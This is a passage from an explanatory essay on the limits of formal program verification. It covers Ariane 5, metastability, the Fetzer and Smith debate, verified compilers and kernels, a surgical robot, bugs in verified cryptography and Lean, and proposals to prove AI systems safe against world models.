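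The failed conversion raised an exception, which is a processor's signal that it can't complete an instruction. The specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing the details and shutting down its processor. The standby unit did this first, and the active unit followed within the next 72-millisecond cycle.

The on-board computer now had no working unit to switch to. The active unit was transmitting a diagnostic bit pattern, and the computer read part of it as flight data. It therefore swung the nozzles of the two boosters, and then of the main engine, as far as they could go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air pulled the boosters off the main stage. The separation triggered the self-destruct system about 39 seconds after the start of the flight sequence.

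No hardware had broken; both units followed their specification, and the nozzles moved as commanded. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which usually affect one unit at a time, so it makes sense to shut down the faulty unit and use the other. But a software error affects both units if they run the same software. The Inquiry Board considered the shutdown the fatal decision and suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimate of the rocket's orientation. Restarting them was not feasible because a unit can't easily recalculate its orientation in flight.

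Ignoring the exception would probably have saved the rocket, since nothing in flight depended on the alignment value. But ignoring exceptions wouldn't be safe in general. In Patcas and colleagues' voltage example, a register silently wraps from 256 to 0, and the wrong value goes directly to the output.

A ground test with simulated flight signals would have revealed the problem. The project had planned to use the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software substitutes. The Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for that decision, but saw a definite risk in relying on separate tests of the units or their earlier use on Ariane 4.

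A car's brake computer can usually restart, but the brakes need an input in the meantime. Many microcontrollers disconnect their output pins during a reset, and a resistor on the circuit board sets the voltage. If the resistor pulls the brake signal to zero and the restart takes one second, the car reaches the lorry at 20 m/s just as the program restarts.

### Buridan's principle

A machine may also have no output in time because it hasn't finished choosing between two good ones. In the problem of Buridan's ass, named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey standing exactly halfway between two bales of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, generalised the problem to physical devices. No device can be guaranteed to choose between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a quantity that varies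 continuously.

Lamport's argument relies on continuity. The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and *A*ₜ(*x*) is the donkey's position at time *t* if it starts at *x*. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so *A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that in any physical system, a small enough change in the starting point changes the later position only slightly. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, *A*ₜ(*x*) therefore passes through every value in between. So for every *t*, there are starting points from which the donkey is still between the bales at time *t*, even if *t* is late enough for it to have starved.

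Lamport applies the same argument to a driver at a railway crossing without a gate. On arrival, the driver crosses if the train is still far away and waits if it is already there. The car's position when the train reaches the crossing depends continuously on when the driver arrived, so for some arrival times the car is on the track.

Telling the driver to stop whenever he can't decide doesn't solve the problem, because he then has to decide whether he is undecided, and that too depends on a continuous quantity. Lamport also rejects the suggestion that random vibration will break the tie, as it would for a ball balanced on a knife edge. He argues that vibration prevents anyone from balancing the ball deliberately, but that if the ball is in a random position, vibration is as likely to delay its fall as to cause it. The assumption of continuity is harder to defend in quantum physics, where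 some measurements give only discrete results. Lamport believes that the principle survives there, but he has no general proof.

Electronic circuits have the same problem. A simple one-bit memory cell is a ring of two inverters, which can rest with either output high and the other low. It also has a balanced state between the two, at about 2.5 V, like the inverter connected to itself. If the cell samples a signal while the signal is changing, it can start near this balance and stay there for a while, which engineers call metastability. Lamport's example is a computer checking whether an external device has requested its attention. Some of its circuits may read 2.5 V as 0 and others as 1, so some act as if the device had made a request and others as if it hadn't. He writes that the problem went unrecognised for years because engineers didn't believe that a binary circuit could produce a half.

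Waiting makes indecision rare. Near the balance point, a small initial imbalance *v*₀ grows roughly as *v*₀e^(*t*/τ), where τ is a time constant of the circuit. The cell is still undecided at time *t* only if *v*₀ was smaller than some fixed voltage times e^(−*t*/τ), so the probability of indecision falls exponentially with time. If one nanosecond of waiting cuts it to a tenth, ten nanoseconds cut it to a ten-billionth. Lamport describes a computer that allows time for the decision by responding to a request a few instructions later than it could.

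The braking car's converter makes this kind of choice whenever it turns a voltage into a number. A voltage on the border between two numbers is usually harmless, because either number is almost right. The choice matters more if the program brakes fully below 25 m and not at all above, since neighbouring numbers on either side of 25 m then lead to opposite commands. Designers can avoid this by having the braking force increase gradually as the distance shrinks, which removes the discrete choice from the braking rule.

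They can't do the same for a switch to a fallback controller, because the switch either happens or doesn't. Suppose the car switches when its solver misses a deadline, and the solver runs on a separate clock. The solver may then finish so close to the deadline that the switching circuit becomes metastable. If the circuit is allowed ten extra nanoseconds to settle, the car travels 0.2 micrometres in that time, whereas it travels a metre during a missed 50-millisecond cycle. For this car, metastability is therefore a much smaller danger than a late solver or a status code that the program never checks.

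## The view that a proof covers only the model

An engineer who finds the contradiction in a vacuous proof's assumptions can repair the proof. But some philosophers and engineers argue that even a proof with consistent assumptions and correct steps can't guarantee what a machine will do, because the proof is about mathematical descriptions.

The view that a proof covers only the model is an objection to program verification, the practice of proving that a program meets its specification. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces the practice to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each showed how to prove a small program correct. Turing presented his proof at a conference in Cambridge in 1949. By 1985 the US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on program verification, and people were asking whether it could make the computers that warn of a nuclear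 attack safe.

### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report, because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The station had detected its own radar signals reflecting off the moon, which had risen. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, takes the story from a 1972 book that relied on newspaper reports. He adds that the first attempt to override the fault failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

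Smith argued that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm. The designers of a computer system first decide what it will take into account. A program that sets drug doses might include the patient's weight but not their taste in music. Some traffic lights detect vehicles by their metal, so they often miss bicycles. Smith once saw a tractor halfway across a junction when the lights changed for the cross traffic. Designers have to leave things out because a model that included everything would be too complicated to use, but the machine still acts on the whole world, including what they left out.

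A proof of correctness compares the program with the specification, and people write both in terms of the same model. The moon was in neither, so comparing them would not have revealed it. Smith considered the word "correctness" somewhere between misleading and immoral here, and preferred "relative consistency". (He meant only that the two texts agree, which is different from the condition Gunter and colleagues later gave that name.)

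A program and its specification can agree without matching what anyone wanted. In Smith's example, the specification is that the program must return two numbers whose product is a given number. A programmer proves that a program meets it, enters 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. If the programmer rules out 1, the next version may return −1 and −14.

Smith held that nobody had a theory of how a model corresponds to the world. Model theory, a subject in logic, covers how sentences correspond to a model. Simulation doesn't show whether the model fits the world, because programmers build the simulated world from the same model. More careful designers might have thought of the moon but would have missed something else. Smith imagined a contract for a refrigerator that stays between 3 and 6 degrees. A customer could unplug the refrigerator or run a toaster inside it, and the contract probably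 doesn't forbid the refrigerator to fling projectiles when the door opens.

Smith still thought proofs were useful, since writing one forces people to state their model and often exposes mistakes in it. But he considered a proof added insurance at best, and no replacement for long use in the real setting. Missile-defence systems are hard to test this way because nobody can try them out in a real war. At Thule, people prevented a disaster partly because they knew where Khrushchev was, which the radar system did not take into account.

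### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), concluding that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

1. A guarantee of performance has to be certain.
2. Deductive proof gives certainty, but only about abstract things.
3. An algorithm, which is a procedure considered apart from any machine, is abstract, so people can prove what it does.
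4. A program running on a computer is a cause of physical events, such as a change in the voltage on a brake cable.
5. People can find out what a physical cause will do only through experience, which never gives certainty.
6. So no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

For example, anyone can prove that the formula *v*²/16 gives 25 when *v* is 20. To find out whether the computer in a particular car will produce 25, someone has to run it or rely on experience with similar computers.

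The paper caused an uproar. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other researchers in the field called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, because verification researchers didn't promise an absolute guarantee, and that he had ignored proofs about compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied in print that compilers, operating systems and hardware are physical things too. He distinguished "absolute" verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from "relative" verification, which applies to them but isn't conclusive. He also denied having called verification useless. He objected that people might pursue it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance.

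Fetzer named the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, as someone who actually held the view he was attacking. Rapaport's reading list on the debate, *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), reproduces the statements at issue. In one, Hoare wrote that people could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it "in any given environment". But in another he accepted that, even after proofs of the program, compiler and hardware, confidence would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". In 1986, he followed some of his boldest claims with the admission that "nothing is as I have described it, neither computers nor programs".

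So Hoare had already conceded much of Fetzer's point about physical machines, but his concession doesn't cover Smith's point. More reliable electronics wouldn't have prevented the false alarm at Thule, because they would have detected the moon just as well.

### Jackson's dictum and the Kopetz principle

Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. Michael Jackson, who devised the scheme of five descriptions with three others, adapted the remark in 2015, writing that in a system that controls the material world, "formal reasoning can demonstrate the presence of error, but never its absence". E. G. Daylight, who interviewed Jackson, quotes this sentence in a blog post, along with a 1998 version in which Jackson spoke only of errors in descriptions.

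The earlier version is easier to defend. If two descriptions contradict each other, an engineer can know without looking at the world that at least one of them is false. If they are consistent, both may still be false. But formal reasoning can't always show that the machine itself has an error. Suppose the brakes in the model slow the car at 8 m/s², and a calculation shows that the car hits a lorry first seen 24 m away. If the real brakes can manage 9 m/s², the car stops safely in about 22 m, even though the calculation is correct for the model.

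Jackson's dictum doesn't favour testing over proof either. If Dijkstra's remark is also right, engineers have no method that shows a machine is free of errors.

Lee applies the Kopetz principle to any definitive statement about a system, though he qualifies this with "arguably". In a 2012 talk that Daylight quotes, Lee had applied it only to "many" predictive properties, such as timeliness and reliability. In Lee's account, engineers prove something about the model and infer that the machine behaves the same way. The inference is only as good as the match between the two, which is always approximate. He quotes Solomon Golomb's warning that "you will never strike oil by drilling through the map", but adds that this doesn't make maps less valuable. His own programme is to build hardware that matches its model more closely.

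One of Lee's examples shows why even determinism, the property of having exactly one behaviour for given inputs, belongs to models. Two billiard balls, each with mass 1 and speed 1 m/s, approach a stationary ball of mass 2 from opposite sides, and the collisions lose no energy. If the left ball arrives first, the middle ball ends up moving left at 0.37 m/s, and if the right ball arrives first, the middle ball ends up moving right at the same speed. These results hold however short the interval between the arrivals. When both balls arrive at exactly the same moment, both outcomes are consistent with Newton's laws, so the model no longer determines what happens, although real balls still move in some particular way.

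### Whether the argument rules out all applied mathematics

Astronomers can predict eclipses by calculation even though eclipses are physical events. The logician Barwise (1989) used this kind of comparison in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* to ask what Fetzer had shown, and distinguished two ways of applying mathematics to the world.

In the axiomatic method, people state assumptions about real things and deduce consequences. An engineer might assume that this car's brakes slow it by at least 8 m/s² and deduce that it stops from 20 m/s within 25 m. The conclusion is about the car, and it is true if the assumption is. In the modelling method, the engineer defines a mathematical object, such as a point that moves along a line and slows at 8 m/s², and proves a theorem about the point. The theorem applies to the car only if the point resembles it closely enough. Barwise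 thought people usually could not prove either the assumption or the resemblance.

This distinction weakens the claim that a proof can only be about a model. In the axiomatic method, the engineer proves a conditional statement about the car itself, that if the brakes are this good, the car stops in time. Fetzer's second step, which confines deduction to abstract things, is therefore too strong. The conclusion that the car stops in time is uncertain only because the assumption about the brakes is uncertain.

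The same uncertainty affects every other use of mathematics in engineering, and Barwise thought computers were among the easier things to model. Bevier and two colleagues, critics of Fetzer whose letter Barwise quotes, went further and argued that the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical function was too small to matter. That is usually true, but not for the inverter whose output is connected to its input, which settles at a voltage that counts as neither true nor false.

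Barwise was also confident that assumptions close to the truth lead to conclusions close to the truth, provided the world is "continuous enough". Safety requirements are often not continuous in this sense. Suppose a lorry appears 25.5 m ahead and the brakes deliver 7.8 m/s² instead of 8. The assumption is off by only 2.5 percent, but the conclusion that the car never hits the lorry is false. The car hits it at about 1.5 m/s, so a prediction of impact speed would have been nearly right. In software, even a numerical prediction can be far off. In the voltage converter that Patcas and colleagues describe, changing the reading from 127 to 128 drops the output from nearly 5 V to 0 V.

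Barwise's reply therefore works best for the computer itself. He separated the correctness of a program from the correctness of a whole computer system, which also depends on its surroundings and its users. He wrote that many supposed bugs come from situations nobody anticipated, and that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs and habits. He agreed on this point with Smith, whom he cited.

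Fetzer accepted that verification can exist as applied mathematics, and he later insisted in an online discussion that he had always said so. Much of the quarrel was therefore about whether "proof" and "guarantee" were suitable words for the result. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether.

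### Attempts to refute Fetzer by logic

Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on the machine, and accuses Fetzer of confusing the two. According to Hähnle, Fetzer starts from the fact that nobody can formally verify code and wrongly concludes that nobody can verify programs. But Fetzer made nearly the same distinction, calling the abstract thing an "algorithm" and the physical one a "program". Apart from terminology, they agree about what people can prove, but disagree about how much the gap between the mathematical object and the running code matters. Hähnle considers the gap small because compilers are robust and computers correct many of their own errors.

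Hähnle argues, more usefully, that even the mathematical object depends on a choice. For example, he considers a procedure that adds 1 to a whole number. With ordinary whole numbers, the result is always larger than the input. In Java, the largest number of the standard integer type is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it gives −2,147,483,648. Many verification tools let engineers assume ordinary whole numbers because the proofs are easier. Whether that is acceptable depends on the program's purpose, and Hähnle concedes that Fetzer's criticism applies when nobody has specified that purpose.

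Ladkin (2019) gives a much shorter refutation in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. So verification is possible, even for a program running on real hardware.

For the braking car, such a specification might be "the brake command is either full braking or something else". Ladkin's proof is valid, and it refutes the literal claim that nobody could ever verify a running program. But the specification permits every possible crash. A specification that rules out even one crash also rules out some physical behaviour of the computer, so its proof needs an assumption about the hardware. Ladkin adds that verification isn't enough for dependability, because engineers also have to check that the specification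 is right.

The logician Selmer Bringsjord argues that Fetzer's position refutes itself. He compares Fetzer to someone who uses modus tollens (the rule that "A implies B" and "B is false" together give "A is false") to argue against modus tollens. One way to develop this objection is to note that people check arguments with physical brains, which can fail just as computers can. If the possibility of physical failure makes a proof about a program uncertain, it makes Fetzer's own argument uncertain too.

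This is a good objection to demanding absolute certainty, since no proof in any subject would meet that standard. But even a flawless proof doesn't establish how the real brakes will behave, because that depends on facts that have to be observed, such as whether the road is wet.

### Descriptions that are partial but true

Ladkin also disputes the premises of Smith's argument. He distinguishes a replica from an abstraction. A model aeroplane in a wind tunnel is a replica, and its length and material differ from those of the real aeroplane. The statement that a jacket is red is an abstraction, which leaves out the jacket's size and pockets but is no less true for that. Ladkin argues that some specifications are abstractions, so they describe the world directly, though incompletely, without building a replica of it.

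He also argues that if designers had access only to their models, they could not tell what the models represented. George Berkeley made a similar objection to John Locke, who held, on a common reading, that people perceive only ideas in their minds. Berkeley objected that people could then never know whether their ideas resembled anything. Designers must therefore have some access to the world, so in some cases they could describe it without a model.

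Smith moves too quickly from the fact that models are partial to the conclusion that reasoning from them can't be guaranteed correct. If every assumption in a proof is true, the conclusion is true, however much the assumptions leave out. "The brakes slow the car by at least 5 m/s²" omits almost everything about the car, yet it may be all that a proof needs. The system at Thule went wrong because it in effect assumed, falsely, that only missiles would produce such radar echoes.

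Smith's conclusion holds even after this repair. He was right that a proof about the warning system need not have mentioned the moon. Designers still have to establish that their assumptions are true, and no proof can replace the observation and measurement this requires. Smith himself gave the example of a robot that uses cameras or force sensors to check whether its claw has really gripped a wheel.

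Ladkin offers a way to keep a proof valid when the hardware may fail. Instead of proving that the system meets a condition, the engineer proves that either it meets the condition or the hardware has failed. If the condition turns out to be false, a hardware engineer should investigate rather than a programmer. Engineers can treat the environment in the same way and prove that either the car stops in time or one of the stated assumptions about the road is false. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 5 m/s², that statement is true even though the car hits a lorry 30 m away. Investigators can infer from the proof that an assumption was false, but to prevent the crash, someone needed to measure the road's grip beforehand.

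## The view that proofs with tested assumptions are good evidence

Barwise's comparison of verification with the rest of applied mathematics also supports the case for proofs. Paulson points out that Newton's laws are accurate enough to land a man on the moon, though they fail for electrons and black holes. Physicists learn where such a model fails by comparing its predictions with observations, and defenders of verification want engineers to treat proofs about machines the same way.

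On this view, once engineers have proved that a machine's program is correct under a list of assumptions, the remaining doubt is about the assumptions, which they can test. For the braking car, they might prove that it stops from 20 m/s before hitting an obstacle if it detects the obstacle from at least 30 m away, the brakes respond within 0.07 seconds, and they then slow the car by at least 7 m/s². Engineers can measure all three quantities on a test track.

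Paulson's essay also contains a reason for dividing the work this way. After a short test drive, an experienced motorist can predict how a car will handle a steep hill it hasn't climbed. Nobody can test software that way, and Paulson compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Brakes that work well at 60 and 80 km/h will almost certainly work at 70, but software can be right for one number and wrong for the next, as in Patcas and colleagues' voltage converter. So a proof helps most with the part of the system where testing is weakest. Physical assumptions have thresholds too, such as the temperature at which a wet road freezes, but they have fewer, and engineers know many of them in advance.

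### What the Viper proof covered

Engineers can test a proof's assumptions only if they know what the proof assumed and covered. A British defence laboratory designed the Viper microprocessor for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants, and promotional material offered "a proof that the chip conforms" to its formal specification. Although Avra Cohn had done the proof work herself, she objected to such claims in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989).

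The designers had described Viper at several levels of detail. The top level gave the effect of each instruction, and the level below split each instruction into a sequence of events. A more concrete "block model" described units such as the arithmetic unit, and the level below that was the circuit of logic gates. Cohn proved that the sequences of events matched the top level. But both descriptions used the same unexamined expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof would have succeeded even if Viper added wrongly. She also worked out what every instruction does in the block model but hadn't finished comparing the results with the top level. As far as she knew, nobody had formally proved anything about the gates, though one designer had checked them by simulation. Another advertisement nevertheless described the gate-level design as proven.

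The top level also said nothing about resetting the chip from outside, so no proof against it could show that a reset works.

Cohn's project found small errors in the top two levels. The manufactured chips apparently didn't have these errors. The manufacturer seems to have worked from different documents, and the chips were on the market before she began on the block model. Because a chip can differ from the documents in this way, a proof about the documents may not apply to the chip. She guessed that this kind of proof still contributed fairly little to the reliability of real systems. She wanted the research to continue, but asked people who call a device "verified" to state which description they mean, which features it leaves out and what the proof assumes.

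Researchers now work closer to the real design. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) reports around 30 bugs in a processor that checks memory access in hardware. Attackers could have exploited some of them, and one overflow affected the bounds check on every load and store. According to the paper, intensive simulation would also have found some of these bugs, but probably few of the more interesting ones, which appear only when several instructions interact.

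### Random programs and a proved compiler

A compiler translates a program into processor instructions, so a compiler bug can make the machine do something that a proof about the program ruled out. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program does. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers, including several that companies routinely use for safety-critical embedded systems.

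Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the majority's was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

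Testers found six mistranslations of one kind in CompCert, all in the front end, which had no proof at the time. In one case, a program compared −1 with a number that could only be 0 or 1, and the translated program wrongly computed that −1 was larger. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover the type conversions involved. Another fault was in the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on one instruction field. CompCert therefore produced instructions with numbers too large for the field, and only the assembler, which runs next, caught them.

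Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years looking for bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which transform and optimise the program, and found none. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in these stages. This is strong evidence that the proof worked, but only for part of the language, because Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory.

John Regehr, a member of the team, later ran two million more programs through newer versions of CompCert and again found no mistranslation. With their optimisers switched off, GCC and LLVM's C compiler, Clang, made only one error between them. Regehr expected both to mistranslate a few programs per million with optimisation on. CompCert's advantage was therefore that it produced faster code without losing reliability. Xavier Leroy, its main developer, replied that Csmith had still helped him find cases where the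 compiler stopped with an internal error. The proof does not cover these cases, because it applies to the code that CompCert outputs and CompCert outputs none when it stops.

### What seL4's developers prove and what they test

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. It has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, according to Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. The project publishes its assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are as follows.

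- About 340 lines of assembly code, on ARM processors, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel and leave it in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it or run it outside its operating conditions.
- The assembly code manages the processor's caches correctly.
- No other device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel's memory.

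Reviewers can read 1,540 lines much more carefully than a whole kernel. On some processors the developers have also removed the compiler from their list of assumptions, because an automatic tool checks the compiler's output against the C code. They admit that one assumption is false. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape, but the model leaves out timing.

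Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, what the developers still test. They test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations without a proof, and how the kernel behaves with other software. They also test the proved code to confirm that its functions do what users expect and to measure its speed. Speed matters for a brake controller, and a proof of functional correctness doesn't rule out a correct command arriving too late.

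### Two flaws in a surgical robot

seL4 and CompCert are programs, and their proofs don't have to describe a plant. Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, analysed a robot for surgery at the base of the skull, where the plant is a cutting tool that the surgeon and the robot hold together. Before the operation, the surgeon marks off a safe region with flat virtual boundaries. The robot lets the tool move freely until it is within a distance *D* of a boundary, and then resists more and more. At distance *d* it removes a fraction 1 − *d*/*D* of the tool's speed towards the boundary, so at the boundary it should remove all of it. An earlier team had built the robot and tested it on a cadaver.

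Kouskoulas and colleagues used KeYmaera, software for building proofs in Platzer's logic of hybrid programs. They first proved that the robot's tool never crosses a single boundary, but their model let the robot respond instantly, like Platzer's ping-pong paddle. Extending the proof to any number of boundaries would have required a program loop that runs at every instant, which the logic doesn't allow. That drew their attention to the real robot's response delay, which can be up to 18.2 milliseconds. In that time a tool moving at 100 mm/s travels 1.8 mm, so if *D* is smaller than that, the tool can cross the whole resisting zone before the robot reacts. The team changed the algorithm to predict where the tool would be at the end of each cycle.

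The new version was safe for one boundary but not for two that meet at an acute angle, because the robot corrects for boundaries one at a time. Suppose the boundaries meet at 60 degrees and the tool is almost touching both. It moves parallel to boundary B and approaches boundary A at 20 mm/s. Cancelling the motion towards A makes the tool move towards B at 10 mm/s, and cancelling that makes it move towards A again at 5 mm/s, so it can slip out where the boundaries meet. The attempted proof produced a counterexample. The designers had noticed an irregularity at acute angles but hadn't known what it would do in practice.

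In the final design, the robot scales down the tool's whole velocity, so correcting for one boundary can't undo the correction for another. The 156,024-step proof covers any number of boundaries at any angles. It still assumes that the surgeon's force changes at a steady rate within each cycle and replaces the robot's varying sensitivity to force with a constant. It covers the algorithm rather than the code that runs on the robot.

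In Muehlhauser's interview, *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer distinguishes verification, which establishes whether engineers built the system right, from validation, which establishes whether they built the right system and includes checking that the model fits reality. The acute-angle flaw was a verification problem, since the algorithm was unsafe even in an accurate model. With the delay, the proof was valid and the problem was one of validation. The team found that mistake partly because the simple model happened not to extend to more boundaries.

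### Failures in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search of more than eight months for bugs in three verified research prototypes that keep data consistent across several computers. The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the code connecting the proved part to the operating system or network, which was typically only a few hundred lines long. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. In one system, the proved algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages, so a late copy of an old update could overwrite a newer one. The researchers also built a testing tool for the connecting code, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

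Unverified systems of this kind have many protocol bugs, so the result favours proof. But Jones (2017) objected on a system-safety mailing list that verified systems should be compared with systems that received the same resources but used other techniques. Neither this study nor the CompCert tests made that comparison, so they show that proof works better than ordinary practice, but not that it is the best use of the money. The cost of proof is now falling quickly. Donaldson, who left formal methods for testing because proofs didn't scale, reports that AI models since late 2025 have made large proofs far easier, and that he completed a sizeable proof in the proof assistant Lean without having used it before.

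AI agents have also written and proved a whole compression library in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes how another AI agent attacked the library with 105 million test runs. The tests found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they crashed its archive reader, which had no proof, and exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

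The proof checker can be wrong. In July 2026, Lean (2026) announced a repair to its kernel, the small core that checks every proof, because a malicious program could make it accept a proof of any statement at all. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported another bug in September. According to a notice published by Openwall (2026), a computer security site, a manufacturer that had used Lean proofs as safety evidence for a car or an aircraft would have to check them again with a repaired kernel. An engineer is unlikely to trigger the July flaw by accident. But the checker's faults matter more for AI-written proofs, because Donaldson's case for them is that a checker examines what the AI writes, so nobody has to trust the AI.

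In a dispute over cryptographic software, Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reported on HACL*, a library of 245,000 lines of verified source code used in Firefox and Linux. In nine years, his team twice found errors in its specifications, while users more often found bugs in 1,800 lines of supporting C code that had no proof. He added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of a newer library, libcrux.

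Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) replied with three errors. The firm, which audits cryptography, was already in a bitter quarrel with libcrux's developers, but it published the faulty lines. Two of the errors were in the specification. One function should turn 0 into 0, but for one setting the specification gave 832, because somebody had copied a rounding constant from the function above. The running code was correct, so it could not have been proved to match the specification, but the build system accepted the match without checking it. The third error was a lemma stating that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit, which survived because the build skipped slow proofs by default. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) later counted thirteen vulnerabilities in the developers' libraries, nine in code without proofs and four in specifications and proofs.

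### What the list leaves out

A published list of assumptions for libcrux would probably not have included "somebody has run the proofs". The people who write such lists can leave out assumptions they haven't thought of or consider too obvious to mention.

Proof tools prevent some omissions, such as a forgotten piece of C code. *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on seL4's forum, explains that the prover starts from every kernel entry point and fails unless each function it reaches has a proof or an explicit assumption. But the tool can't detect what the formal model omits. seL4's developers acknowledge this about virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that separates programs and can also change how the kernel reads its own memory. They had to work out for themselves which conditions make the kernel's memory behave normally, and the proof doesn't force them to find every one. CompCert's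 developers had the same difficulty with the 16-bit field.

Platzer replies that engineers often discover missing assumptions when a proof fails. His group first modelled a ground robot among stationary obstacles, then allowed the obstacles to move anywhere. The proof failed until they added a limit on the obstacles' speed. The resulting controller avoided narrow doorways, although nobody had put corners into the model. This frustrated the researchers who tried it, until they realised that something could come round the corner before the robot saw it. A separate controller, developed without proofs, treated walls as fixed and kept colliding in simulation. Its developers confirmed that partly hidden obstacles had caused trouble in practice.

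The method worked because the model allowed the obstacles to do almost anything, so fewer assumptions could be false. The method wouldn't have added the moon to the warning system at Thule, because a model that contains only missiles has no moon whose behaviour could be relaxed. For such cases, Platzer recommends recording every assumption and testing whether the model has the ordinary properties everyone expects. Engineers can also check some assumptions while the system runs. He accepts that if the model contains a mistake, they would still have "a true, undeniable proof, which just does not apply to reality".

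The defenders' case is therefore strongest where the proved part has a narrow boundary and people can examine everything that crosses it. A compiler, which takes in text and puts out instructions, comes close to this. A car on a public road is far from meeting these conditions, so its list of assumptions will always be less complete.

### World models for AI

AI systems that act in the world have the widest boundary. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes proving that such systems are safe relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that nobody can obtain such models for the threats that matter most. For example, a proof that an AI won't help to start an epidemic would need a model of biology and human behaviour.

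Platzer had answered an older argument of this kind, Levitt's 1999 claim that robots in open surroundings can't have models of everything they might meet and so should choose their actions by decision theory. Platzer replied that decision theory needs even more models, including models of the robot's beliefs and of the cost of each action. By the same reasoning, anyone who predicts that an AI will be safe relies on some model, with or without a proof. Dickson's objection is therefore a weaker reason to prefer other methods of prediction, though a proof still needs a model that is accurate enough.

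Some current work avoids the problem by proving less. Donaldson's Keystone project, funded by the British research agency ARIA, aims to produce formally verified software for serving language models. Engineers can specify how such software should handle requests and responses without modelling the outside world, but even a complete proof would not cover what happens when somebody follows a language model's advice.

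## The view that the machine should be built to fit the model

Lee wants engineers to change the machine so that more of a proof's assumptions become true, rather than just test those assumptions. They can do this when the model came first, as a design for the machine, because a manufacturer can throw away a chip that doesn't match the design.

Chip makers already work this way, designing with synchronous digital logic, a model in which every wire carries a 0 or a 1 and all stored values change together when a clock ticks. Real circuits contain thermal noise and crystal defects, and no two chips are quite alike. Designers still make the circuit fit the model by setting the clock slow enough for the voltages to settle before the next tick, and by avoiding loops such as the inverter connected to itself. Lee writes that the resulting chips routinely perform the same logical function billions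 of times a second for years without an error.

The model is also deterministic, so each input has one correct output. A manufacturer can test a chip against that output and decide whether to ship it, which is harder when a model allows many outputs for the same input.

### Two correct runs and one collision

Lee objects that software gives up this precision. The circuits under a program keep time to less than a nanosecond, but C, the most widely used language for embedded systems, has no way to express when something should happen. Lee (2006) writes in *Cyber-Physical Systems* that correct execution of a program "has nothing to do with time". To set a timer, the programmer writes bits to a particular memory address. In C this is an ordinary write to memory, and its effect on the timer depends on the hardware.

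Suppose a lorry appears 25.5 m ahead of the braking car, which needs 25 m to stop. The program computes "full braking" in 5 milliseconds in one run and 45 in another. In the first run, the car travels 0.1 m before the brakes act and stops 0.4 m short of the lorry. In the second, it travels 0.9 m before the brakes act and hits the lorry at about 2.5 m/s. Both runs are correct by the definition of C, and both finish within the 50-millisecond cycle.

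Such variation is common because processor designers aim for a good average speed. For example, an instruction finishes sooner if its data are in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

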